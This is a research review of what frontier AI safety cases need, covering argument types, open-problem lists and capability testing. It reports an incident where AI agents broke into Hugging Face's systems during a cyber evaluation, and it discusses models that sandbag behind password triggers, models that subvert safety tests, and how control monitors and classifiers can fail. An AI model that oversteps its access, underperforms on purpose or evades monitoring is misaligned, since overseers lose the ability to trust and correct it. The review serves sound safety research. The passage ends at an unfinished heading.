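# Research Needed to Make Safety Cases for Frontier AI Viable

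## What a safety case is, and where current ones stop

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power, railways and petrochemical plants require one before they grant a licence, and makers of aircraft and self-driving cars write them to inform their own decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, builders mostly showed safety by following design rules, which critics came to think gave them too little reason to examine their own systems. A safety case makes the builder responsible for that examination. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many of them say that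 nobody can yet write an adequate case for the systems that worry them most.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a standard definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. A model that is safe on its developer's servers may be unsafe once anyone can download it, so a safety case applies only to a model in a particular deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which comes from the safety-engineering tradition, similarly describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

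Buhl and colleagues stress two differences between a safety case and the documents AI companies already publish. First, a safety case concerns outcomes, so listing tests run or standards met is not enough, and the developer must explain why they make harm unlikely. Second, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. Most large developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they find them. A safety case covers a single system, and in it the developer must also justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model just under a capability threshold is safe enough to release. Some engineers think safety cases give false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do.

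### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and fill in each for an imaginary model.

The scope of a safety case is the system, its setting and the conditions under which the case holds. Their model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is open to anyone with a free online account, and runs alongside an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

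The objective, or top-level claim, is the statement to be proved. Here, the claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which the example defines as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

The argument connects the objective to the evidence. In this example, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event because it crosses none of the capability red lines that experts helped set. The evidence consists of a report on how the developer searched for risks, the results of the expert consultation, the capability tests with their code, the findings of an outside red team (people assigned to find failures), and a forecast of how much more capable later improvements could make the model.

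Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice. Its weakness is that the objective is a probability but almost none of the evidence is. A test report can show that the model fails at a task, but getting from there to 1 in 10 million depends on expert judgement about whether the red lines are in the right place and whether some route to disaster crosses none of them. The developer has to support the figure by argument, because operating experience could not establish it. If a system ran for *n* years without such an event, the usual 95% upper bound on its yearly rate would be about 3/*n*, so supporting the figure that way would take about 30 million years without an event.

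Nobody has settled what chance of catastrophe is acceptable either. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1% over a deployment window as an example. For a one-year window, that is ten thousand times more permissive than the figure above. Both figures are placeholders. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as a qualitative claim of acceptable risk or a capability threshold that stands in for risk, and later ones to move towards measuring risk directly.

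### Four kinds of argument

The imaginary developer above chose one way of arguing among several. Clymer and colleagues sort the options into four: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In the standard form, a red team first lists the strategies that users or the system itself could follow if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Next, the developer fine-tunes the system on those tasks, perhaps using human demonstrations, so that failure reflects a lack of ability. If the system still fails, the developer must also show that it will keep failing as people modify it during deployment, and that the red team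 was about as good at finding strategies as the people it stands in for. The second claim is hard to show because outsiders can keep building new software around a model after the red team has finished.

A control argument has the same structure but takes into account the restraints on the system. The developer concedes that the system might be able to cause the harm if it were free to act, but claims that the measures around it prevent this. For example, a model might be able to help build a weapon of mass destruction if it had open internet access, but a monitoring system stops it. The argument deliberately assumes that some users and some models will try to cause harm using the best strategy available to them, so the red team tries to beat the safeguards as they would.

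In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but reliably will not. Evaluators establish that it behaves well across a wide variety of circumstances, and the developer then argues that this will continue after release. The second step is harder because users collectively put far more effort into breaking a model than evaluators do, and a rare input that never came up in testing may come up among millions of conversations. A model might also behave well deliberately until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances.

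Deference arguments are for systems too complex for people to assess. The developer uses the judgement of an AI adviser as evidence, and must show that the adviser is at least as reliable as human decision-makers. Because the adviser must itself be trustworthy, a deference argument includes a trustworthiness argument and has the same difficulties.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in this order as systems become more powerful. A full safety case can combine them, with different arguments for different parts of a system. Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen concrete arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

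### Why inability arguments are running out

Inability arguments have the best-developed evidence, partly because they require the least. A developer who can show that a model lacks an ability need not know what the model would choose to do with it, or whether the safeguards would hold. Companies had also already done much of the testing, since their safety frameworks centre on tests for dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, arguably make inability arguments without calling them that. They found no well-established methods for the other three kinds of argument in 2024. AISI similarly held that year that existing models could not pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough.

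An argument of this kind works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability, and in 2026 it failed for some severe harms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it tested Astra on 20 newer ones, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

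The designation changes what the developer has to argue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the higher Critical threshold needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it, so the argument has to cover the training run.

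The same shift is less complete for chemical and biological weapons. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making existing weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It also held that Opus 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. So the company still relies on inability for novel weapons and the replacement of researchers, and on safeguards for existing weapons. It is unclear how long the remaining inability claims will hold, and the evidence for them can be thin. MCNAIR independently reviewed the finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, and observed that most of the determination depends on exercises with human experts. These may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

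OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections the company added. The published reasoning combines what Clymer and colleagues call control and trustworthiness arguments. The control part consists of classifiers that screen for cyber misuse, limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The trustworthiness part rests on how Astra behaves in tests. In tests that tried to talk it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in a test modelled on a July 2026 incident in which its agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is evidence of improvement,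 but OpenAI acknowledges that it covers only situations like the test, and it does not by itself yield a probability of catastrophe.

### Three grades of viability

Whether safety cases for frontier AI are viable depends on the standard they must meet. We can divide them into three grades: rudimentary, release-grade and high-assurance.

A rudimentary case makes a developer's existing reasoning explicit, showing which claims rest on which evidence and where the gaps are. It may be wrong, and nobody need rely on it. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could already write such cases with existing techniques, and should, because writing them is how the method will improve. Documents of roughly this kind now exist. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers, for each harm it considers, a threat model (an account of how the harm could come about), the state of the models, the mitigations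 and an overall assessment of risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July provides for regular reports and external review. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and not deployment.

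A release-grade safety case is good enough to decide whether a model is released. Both the company and a competent outsider should find that its evidence supports its conclusion. Companies do release models based on written arguments, but the public record gives little reason to think that those arguments reliably meet this standard. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the clearest test so far. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to some non-public material and examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review covers only one section of one report, and the claim may still be true, but anyone deciding whether to release a model needs adequate evidence for it.

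Safeguard claims can also fail because a safeguard wasn't running on some of the traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access in that period. Any control argument that assumed the classifiers covered all traffic would have been false for those eleven months, however well the classifiers did in tests.

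The companies' own rules do not clearly require safety cases of this grade. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers at certain capability thresholds provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the company does not commit to this unilaterally. Release-grade cases look most attainable when tests show that a model falls far short of a dangerous ability. They remain in dispute at best when the margin is small, or when the argument relies on safeguards and the model's good behaviour.

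A high-assurance case would justify confidence that a system able to cause a catastrophe will not do so, at a level of risk comparable to the 1-in-10-million objective, even if the system were working against its developers. No such case exists. AISI wrote in 2024 that full cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible, and developers have not claimed to have closed the gap since. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It also admits that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning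 its disposition to act as intended, to prevent harm, so the company relies on sandboxes that restrict what the model can reach and trains frontier models without live internet access. A model's trustworthiness is therefore still too weak a basis for a safety case during research, when the model is newest and least understood.

Buhl and colleagues think developers and governments should not wait for the science before using safety cases to inform decisions. They argue that a developer that cannot write an adequate case for a sufficiently dangerous system should not deploy it.

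## What the published lists of open problems say

Since 2024, several groups have listed problems that keep developers from making an adequate safety case. Three of the lists, from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are about safety cases. Two more, both from 2026, cover AI risk management and AI safety research in general, and are relevant because a safety case draws on the same tests, safeguards and decisions.

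### Who wrote the lists, and how

AISI published the earliest list on 23 August 2024, at the start of a research programme on safety cases. It is a statement of plans, so it lists problems AISI expected to face. The first is that methods for measuring and reducing risk from very capable systems all depend on open scientific questions, so a safety case would have to assume the results of experiments nobody has run. The second is that a case needs evidence from failed attempts to break the system, which is weak evidence unless the people trying were skilled. The third is that researchers disagree widely about how likely severe harm is and which safety methods work. AISI responded by starting to write safety case sketches, each a draft for one safety method that assumes some results nobody has yet obtained. It hoped the sketches would show what research was missing.

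Later that year, Buhl and colleagues drew on the literature about safety cases in other industries. They separated technical challenges, which concern the content of a safety case, from institutional ones, which concern the people and processes that review it. The technical challenges are agreeing on a method for writing safety cases and developing safeguards good enough for more dangerous systems. The institutional challenges are setting up a review process, making sure reviewers have enough expertise, and involving third parties. Buhl and colleagues think using safety cases may be inadvisable if developers and regulators don't address the challenges, because people could rely too much on biased or unreliable conclusions.

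AISI returned to the subject with *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how developers could use safety cases. A short accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), names the main open problems. The list comes partly from experience of trying to write safety cases, since some of the problems are technical questions that "come up time and time again" when researchers sketch them.

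The three lists are not independent. Marie Buhl co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 papers. Geoffrey Irving, whom Buhl and colleagues credit with AISI's 2024 statement, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The lists' agreement is therefore unsurprising, and we shouldn't count them as three independent sources.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, used a more systematic method. They took the stages of risk management from international standards, which are planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For each stage, they reviewed the literature, described what the standards require, explained what frontier AI makes harder, and listed the open problems with the people best placed to work on them. They also sorted the problems by cause:

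- Experts lack scientific or technical consensus.
- Frontier AI, or the way developers handle it, conflicts with established risk management.
- Experts agree on what to do, but organisations do it badly or not at all.

The paper proposes no solutions, and it warns that a short list of problems in an area does not mean the area is in good shape, since researchers may not yet understand it well enough to say what is wrong.

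The last list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), came out of a meeting of scientists, developers and officials that Singapore's government hosted in May 2026. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It updates the 2025 edition, which divided research into developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. Both editions accompany the International AI Safety Report, a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ziosi and colleagues cite the Report's 2026 edition as a map of the existing consensus on risks and safety practices, and the Singapore documents add a research agenda. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases have become more prominent in both the Report and the Consensus.

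A document that so many people can accept is good evidence of what the field regards as unsolved, but weaker evidence of how hard each problem is or whether solving it would be enough for a safety case. The 2026 lists also overlap in authorship, since Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore document, co-wrote the risk-management paper.

### Measuring the model

Measurement is a problem on every list, but the emphasis has changed. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues were most concerned with what to measure. The available methods for choosing dangerous capabilities and thresholds were all at an early stage. They were expert judgement, threat models, forecasts and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without a model.

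The questions in AISI's 2025 list are about whether the tests work: how far their results generalise, whether testers are getting a model to show its full ability (elicitation), and whether future models could deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

Ziosi and colleagues describe several weaknesses in tests of AI models. Testers may allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in a thousand independent tries, ten tries would reveal the ability only about 1% of the time, but a user who makes ten thousand tries would almost certainly succeed. Results can also change with small differences in how testers word a prompt or set up the test, which makes it hard to compare models or repeat a finding. Most tests examine a single model in isolation, although developers increasingly deploy systems that interact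 with one another. Few tests involve a representative number of human participants, because such studies are slow and expensive.

Better tests alone would not give a probability of harm, which also depends on who uses the model, what they use it for, and what obstacles they face. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to incorporate test results into a wider model of risk, and they classify this gap as a conflict with established risk management. They attribute problems with the validity of the tests, and with inferring real-world effects from them, to a lack of scientific consensus.

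The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls more specifically for harder tests of offensive cyber ability, and for uplift studies for biological and chemical weapons that come with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. It also calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or aims.

### Deciding what counts as safe enough

The first question in AISI's 2025 list is how to specify the top-level claim. Other industries have answered it with numerical thresholds for particular harms in particular settings. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

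Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. The safeguards that a threshold triggers are hard to justify because nobody has tied the threshold to an accident with an estimated probability and severity.

Many developers also rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. Comparing against a baseline is accepted practice in other fields. European transport regulation, for example, uses the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But AI companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own last model and a competitor's model, and these baselines change over time. If each of ten successive models added 10% to the risk of the one before, the tenth would carry about 2.6 times the original risk, though no single comparison would show an increase of more than 10%. Ziosi and colleagues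 call for a way to measure risk that would detect this kind of accumulation.

This paper lists ten open problems under risk planning, the stage at which an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. It attributes five to conflict with established risk management, five to poor implementation, and none to a lack of scientific consensus. So more experiments alone probably won't tell a developer what top-level claim to make. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the paper names affected members of the public among those who should help. Buhl and colleagues, however, counted agreement on the standard a safety case must meet among the technical challenges. They expected disagreement to grow, since experts already differed about how much assurance existing techniques provide.

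Deciding what a safety case should cover is also difficult. Buhl and colleagues note that companies release frontier systems for open-ended use, so nobody can assess every scenario. They suggest that safety cases might have to cover specific applications rather than general release. Ziosi and colleagues add that other companies modify models and build them into their own products, and that there is no standard way to record these dependencies. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. A sound safety case for the original model could therefore leave out the product that causes harm.

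### Writing and reviewing the argument

The 2024 and 2025 lists give much more attention than the later ones to the safety case as a document. In 2024, AISI asked how much structure a safety case should ideally have. Engineers have standard notations, such as Goal Structuring Notation and Claims Arguments Evidence, for showing which evidence supports which claims. AISI was not sure how much these would help, because the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments whatever the notation. By 2025, AISI was asking instead which notation works best for frontier AI, and also how to quantify confidence in an argument.

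Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up the question about confidence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applying Assurance 2.0, an existing safety engineering method, to an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found confidence hard to quantify, although working through the estimates could improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters (reasons that would break a step in the argument) to investigate first. The paper makes useful progress on how to assess confidence, but it does not give a decision-maker a probability to rely on.

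Buhl and colleagues discuss review in the most detail. They think different parts of a company should write, review and stress-test a safety case. An ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team, but has less time and less direct experience of the models. A regulator would need a secure way to receive confidential documents and might have to pay unusually high salaries to attract staff from industry. Third parties could supply evidence, advise on particular questions or review the whole case. An outside group could also write a "risk case", an argument that the system is unsafe, to counter confirmation bias. They report that in other industries, safety cases without a capable reviewer are prone to significant errors and confirmation bias.

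AISI's 2024 statement adds that a red team needs a strong incentive as well as skill. For instance, if the developer gives a team two weeks and pays it the same whatever it finds, the team's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that an attacker with a year and a strong motive would also fail.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand or verify this oversight. A developer that cites the results of these evaluations in a safety case faces the same difficulties as one making a deference argument.

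### The lists side by side

The table shows where each list addresses the six main gaps. A dash means that the list has no section or item devoted to that gap, not that the problem is solved.

| Gap | AISI (2024) | Buhl and colleagues (2024) | AISI's 2025 list | Ziosi and colleagues (2026) | Singapore Consensus (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Sufficient for models of the time | Choice of capabilities and thresholds | Elicitation, sandbagging, generalisation | Validity, repeatability, link to real harm | Harder cyber tests, uplift studies |
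| Behaviour tests | Whether models will subvert safety methods | Systems may change behaviour to pass | — | How to turn results into estimates of risk | Evaluation awareness, hidden misalignment |
| Interpretability | To detect misalignment or remove it | May be needed if behaviour misleads | — | — | — |
| Deployment context | Evidence on setting, harms and organisation | Broad scope, updates after release | — | System boundaries, foreseeable misuse | Monitoring agents, open-weight models |
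| Argument method | How much structure to use | No agreed method or standard | Top-level claim, notation, confidence | Risk criteria tied to harm | Thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Review | Whether the red team was good enough | Process, expertise, third parties | — | Mostly outside its scope | Verifying oversight by AI systems |

Every list includes the possibility that a model will work against the people checking it. AISI asked in 2024 whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, and later lists usually treat this as a threat to the tests. It affects every kind of argument, because a developer who cannot trust test results has trouble showing that a model is unable to cause harm, is effectively controlled or behaves well.

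Other items appear prominently in only one list. Only Ziosi and colleagues single out shifting baselines as an open problem, and they also name who should work on each problem. AISI's 2025 list is the only one to include quantified confidence as an item. Only Buhl and colleagues set out in detail what a reviewing body would need. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the only list with societal resilience as a main area, by which its contributors mean preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers don't prevent.

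Some of these differences come from choices of scope. Ziosi and colleagues left out monitoring, review and reporting to keep their paper manageable, though they do cover third-party testing. The general lists were not written to work out what a safety case needs, so a research programme could solve many of the problems they list and still leave nobody able to connect the results in one argument. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes an attempt to avoid this by using safety case sketches to find the gaps in particular alignment methods.

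### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 lists' descriptions of the models are now mostly out of date, though their descriptions of the missing methods are less so. At the time, AISI could write that capability tests were enough, and it treated deliberate subversion by a model as disputed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". In 2025 AISI asked whether future models could sandbag, and the question now is how to test models that might.

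AISI also considered the objection that progress might level off before models could cause severe harm, but thought the uncertainty justified preparing for both possibilities. For cyber attacks, the objection now looks wrong. The Singapore document reports that new AI capabilities have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%, and that models have passed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse. Benchmarks don't measure real attacks, but these results are another reason inability arguments are becoming harder to make.

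Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have made the scope problem worse. The same document puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Once the weights are public, users can remove safeguards and the developer cannot monitor how the model is used, so a control argument that depends on filters or on reviewing conversations would fail. The document's contributors consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, and they want developers to test what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

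Researchers also have more written material to work with. Buhl and colleagues counted four companies with published safety frameworks in late 2024, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues counted more than eleven by February 2025. AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyber attacks in November 2024, which gave researchers something concrete to criticise, and OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about training runs in 2026. Progress on evidence for the other kinds of argument is harder to see. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues pointed out that users could easily get around safeguards such as refusals, and the 2026 Singapore document still describes safeguards on biochemical misuse that people can "consistently" circumvent. Ziosi and colleagues found that many controls are too new to have a record in real use, and they say a lack of consensus makes it hard to judge how effective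 the controls are.

This is partly why the Singapore contributors added societal resilience, with measures such as faster software patching and screening of DNA orders. These could reduce the harm from a model whose safeguards fail. They would also complicate a safety case, because a developer that relied on them would need evidence about laboratories, software companies and governments it does not control.

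The later lists also show more clearly that some gaps are not research gaps. According to the Singapore document, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods will not help enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For example, Anthropic ran no bioweapons classifiers on contractor traffic for eleven months. A routine coverage check might have fixed that, but no advance in interpretability or testing theory would have.

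## Testing what a model can do

Other gaps do need research, and capability tests show this well because developers have relied on them longest. A test result supports a safety claim only through a chain of other claims. A threat model implies a capability that the AI model must lack, and test tasks stand in for that capability. The developer compares the model's score on those tasks with a threshold, leaving a safety margin for whatever the testers missed and for improvements after release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out this kind of argument for cyber attacks, along with the main objections to each step.

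### From a threat to a test

The template is an argument that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think a number would suggest more precision than the tests can support. They divide cyber attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. The tests cover only conventional attacks, since nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of. The developer has to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. These measures might fail, because an attack could do harm before the developer notices it, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. So even an inability argument depends partly on how the company behaves, and it is weaker for open-weight models, which nobody can take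 offline.

For conventional attacks, each threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of skill. The developer can concentrate on the threat models that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

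This shortcut saves a lot of testing, but it could mislead. A model might be useless to a novice who can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, but still save an expert weeks of work. It might also let existing attackers launch many more attacks without making them more skilled, or carry out attacks by itself. Goemans and colleagues list the volume of attacks and autonomous action as subjects for further research. They also say that perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases is uncertainty about completeness, including whether a developer has found every relevant threat model.

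The next step is to choose test tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws and another whether it can exploit them. These exercises are easy to score automatically, but the developer has to show that a model that fails them would also fail against real infrastructure. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection. Scoring abilities separately may also miss what the model can do when it combines them. The field needs finer-grained tests, each built for a specific threat model, and evidence that their results predict what happens in the real world.

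### What score is too high?

A threshold should correspond to what real attackers can do. To set one, testers need to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice would each score using only a search engine. Goemans and colleagues think experiments are the best way to find out, but volunteers may be less determined than real attackers or face different constraints. They say the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes inability arguments less credible.

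Another approach is to ask experts what a benchmark score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, that a hypothetical model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that a criminal group using that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder tasks gives a probability for each level of performance. This supplies numbers for one step of a risk model, which the original template did not. However, each probability is still a judgement about real criminals based on an exercise, and is only as accurate as the experts who made it.

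Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain of argument. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the cyber template with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only about 70% (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70). The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Several separate arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence.

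Goemans and colleagues therefore want a systematic way to handle defeaters and decide which ones matter most. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve. Even with this ranking, the developer wouldn't know whether it had found all the defeaters.

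### Getting a model to show its full ability

A low score can mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers failed to draw out its ability. Testers use elicitation to rule out the second explanation. They try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work in steps, and fine-tune it on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers continue until they see no spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement.

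The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes replacing each untrusted person with a red team that is at least as dangerous. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and are probably more skilled. The argument is harder to make for states, which might fine-tune a model on private collections of software flaws that the testers don't have.

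Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. Many tests record a refusal as a failure, although a user who gets around the refusal may find that the model can do the task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. An inability argument depends on the tests done without safeguards.

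Outside testers may not be able to run those tests properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), evaluations also vary greatly in the strength of their evidence. So a developer citing an outside evaluation in a safety case should state how much time and access the evaluators had.

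### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, makes it harder to elicit the model's full capabilities. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought that fine-tuning would usually reveal it. Training a model on correct answers should make it harder for the model to hold back, and a sudden jump in its performance would be suspicious.

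Redwood Research gives several reasons why fine-tuning might still fail. If testers split ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing, a model that sandbags on only one strategically important task might never be trained on that task. Human demonstrations may also teach a worse strategy than the model's own. In one test of AI research ability, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so copying the humans might have lowered the agents' performance.

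*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind test of whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be detected. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless a trigger such as a password appeared. A separate blue team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models, but it still classified only two correctly.

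The red team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It also gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which caused false alarms. The probes worked better than reading transcripts, but these habits caused errors in the probes too.

However, training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. An inability argument only needs to establish what the model can do, not whether it was hiding an ability, so a method that reliably removes sandbagging would be enough. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now. But training on other tasks didn't work, so testers need good examples of the dangerous task itself, which may not exist if the model is better at it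 than any person. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own aims.

Two experiments from 2026 recovered hidden abilities without retraining. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, worked with three small open models that they had made to sandbag in four ways. They proposed that a model's early layers record an intention to underperform along one direction in its internal state, and that a later layer reads this and chooses the answer. Overwriting the recorded value should therefore work only in a window between the last layer that writes it and the first layer that uses it to choose an answer. They measured success with the formula

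*R* = (accuracy after the edit − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy),

so *R* = 1 means that the edit recovered everything the model had been hiding. For three of the four kinds of sandbagging, editing a single layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. The edit failed at every layer for the fourth kind, which disrupts the model's whole internal state across many layers. Tan and colleagues could unlock these models by inserting stored internal data from a password.

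Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They measured which attention heads, the components that move information between words, tend to vary together. When they prompted the models to answer badly, connections within groups of heads weakened in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. They then disabled the heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more ability than disabling randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

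These methods show that hidden abilities can leave traces, but testers can't yet use them to certify an unfamiliar model. Tan and colleagues needed examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging to find the direction to edit, and Niyigaba and colleagues made a similar comparison to find the heads. With an unfamiliar model, testers don't know which answers are honest. The signal can also be small. The connections that Niyigaba and colleagues measured weakened by as little as 0.31 percentage points under sandbagging, while rewording the honest prompt shifted them by up to 0.24. Safety cases next need blind trials like Taylor and colleagues', with many more models, more realistic sandbagging and measured error rates.

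### Measuring how much a model helps people

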